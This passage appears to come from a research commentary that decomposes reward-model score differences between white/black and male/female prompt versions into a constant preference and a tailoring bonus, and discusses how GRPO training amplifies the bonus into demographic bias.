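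The table shows how much a response's score rose when the prompt said "white" instead of "black", or was the male version instead of the female one:

| | Responses written for the white or male prompt | Responses written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Gender | 0.379 | 0.088 |

Demir and colleagues split each row into two parts. One is a constant preference for the white or male prompt, whatever the response. The other is a bonus that a response gets under the prompt it was written for. Moving to the white prompt gives a response written for that prompt its bonus, but takes the bonus away from a response written for the black prompt. For race, this means:

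preference + bonus = 0.331

preference − bonus = 0.153

Adding the equations gives a preference of 0.242, and subtracting them gives a bonus of 0.089. The same calculation for gender gives about 0.23 and 0.15. The preference is the main effect of the prompt, and the bonus is half the interaction between the prompt and the version the response was written for.

This calculation assumes that the bonus is the same size for both sets of responses. If the bonuses can differ, the data determine only their sum, 0.178. As long as neither set is penalised under its own prompt, the preference lies between 0.153, if the whole bonus goes to responses written for the white prompt, and 0.331, if it all goes to the others. For gender, the limits are 0.088 and 0.379. The preference is still positive in both cases, but its size is much less certain.

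The calculation also assumes that the preference is the same for both sets of responses. Excluding responses that contain racial or gendered words could undermine this assumption. If the exclusions removed answers to different questions from the two sets, part of the 0.178 could come from the mix of questions. The sets do seem to have been about the same size, because the overall averages Demir and colleagues report, 0.243 for race and 0.236 for gender, are very close to the unweighted averages of the figures in the table. Comparing the sets within each pair of prompts would be a better check. The exclusions may also make the estimated bonus too small, since a response that mentions the user's race is probably among the most tailored.

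The preference is harder to interpret than the bonus. Reward models learn from comparisons within a prompt, so their training does not determine whether scores should be higher overall under one prompt than under another. Still, the difference was fairly consistent, with the white prompt giving the higher score in 69.0% of comparisons and the male prompt in 73.8%. This difference would matter to anyone who compared scores between prompts.

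A constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels out in GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Demir and colleagues studied, because GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt. The bonus does not cancel, so GRPO can reward a language model for answering the two versions differently. Language models trained with ordinary GRPO became more biased, and ended with a larger gap between demographic groups than any of the alternatives on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions. We would expect this result from the bonus, but the experiment did not remove the bonus alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the increase the bonus caused.
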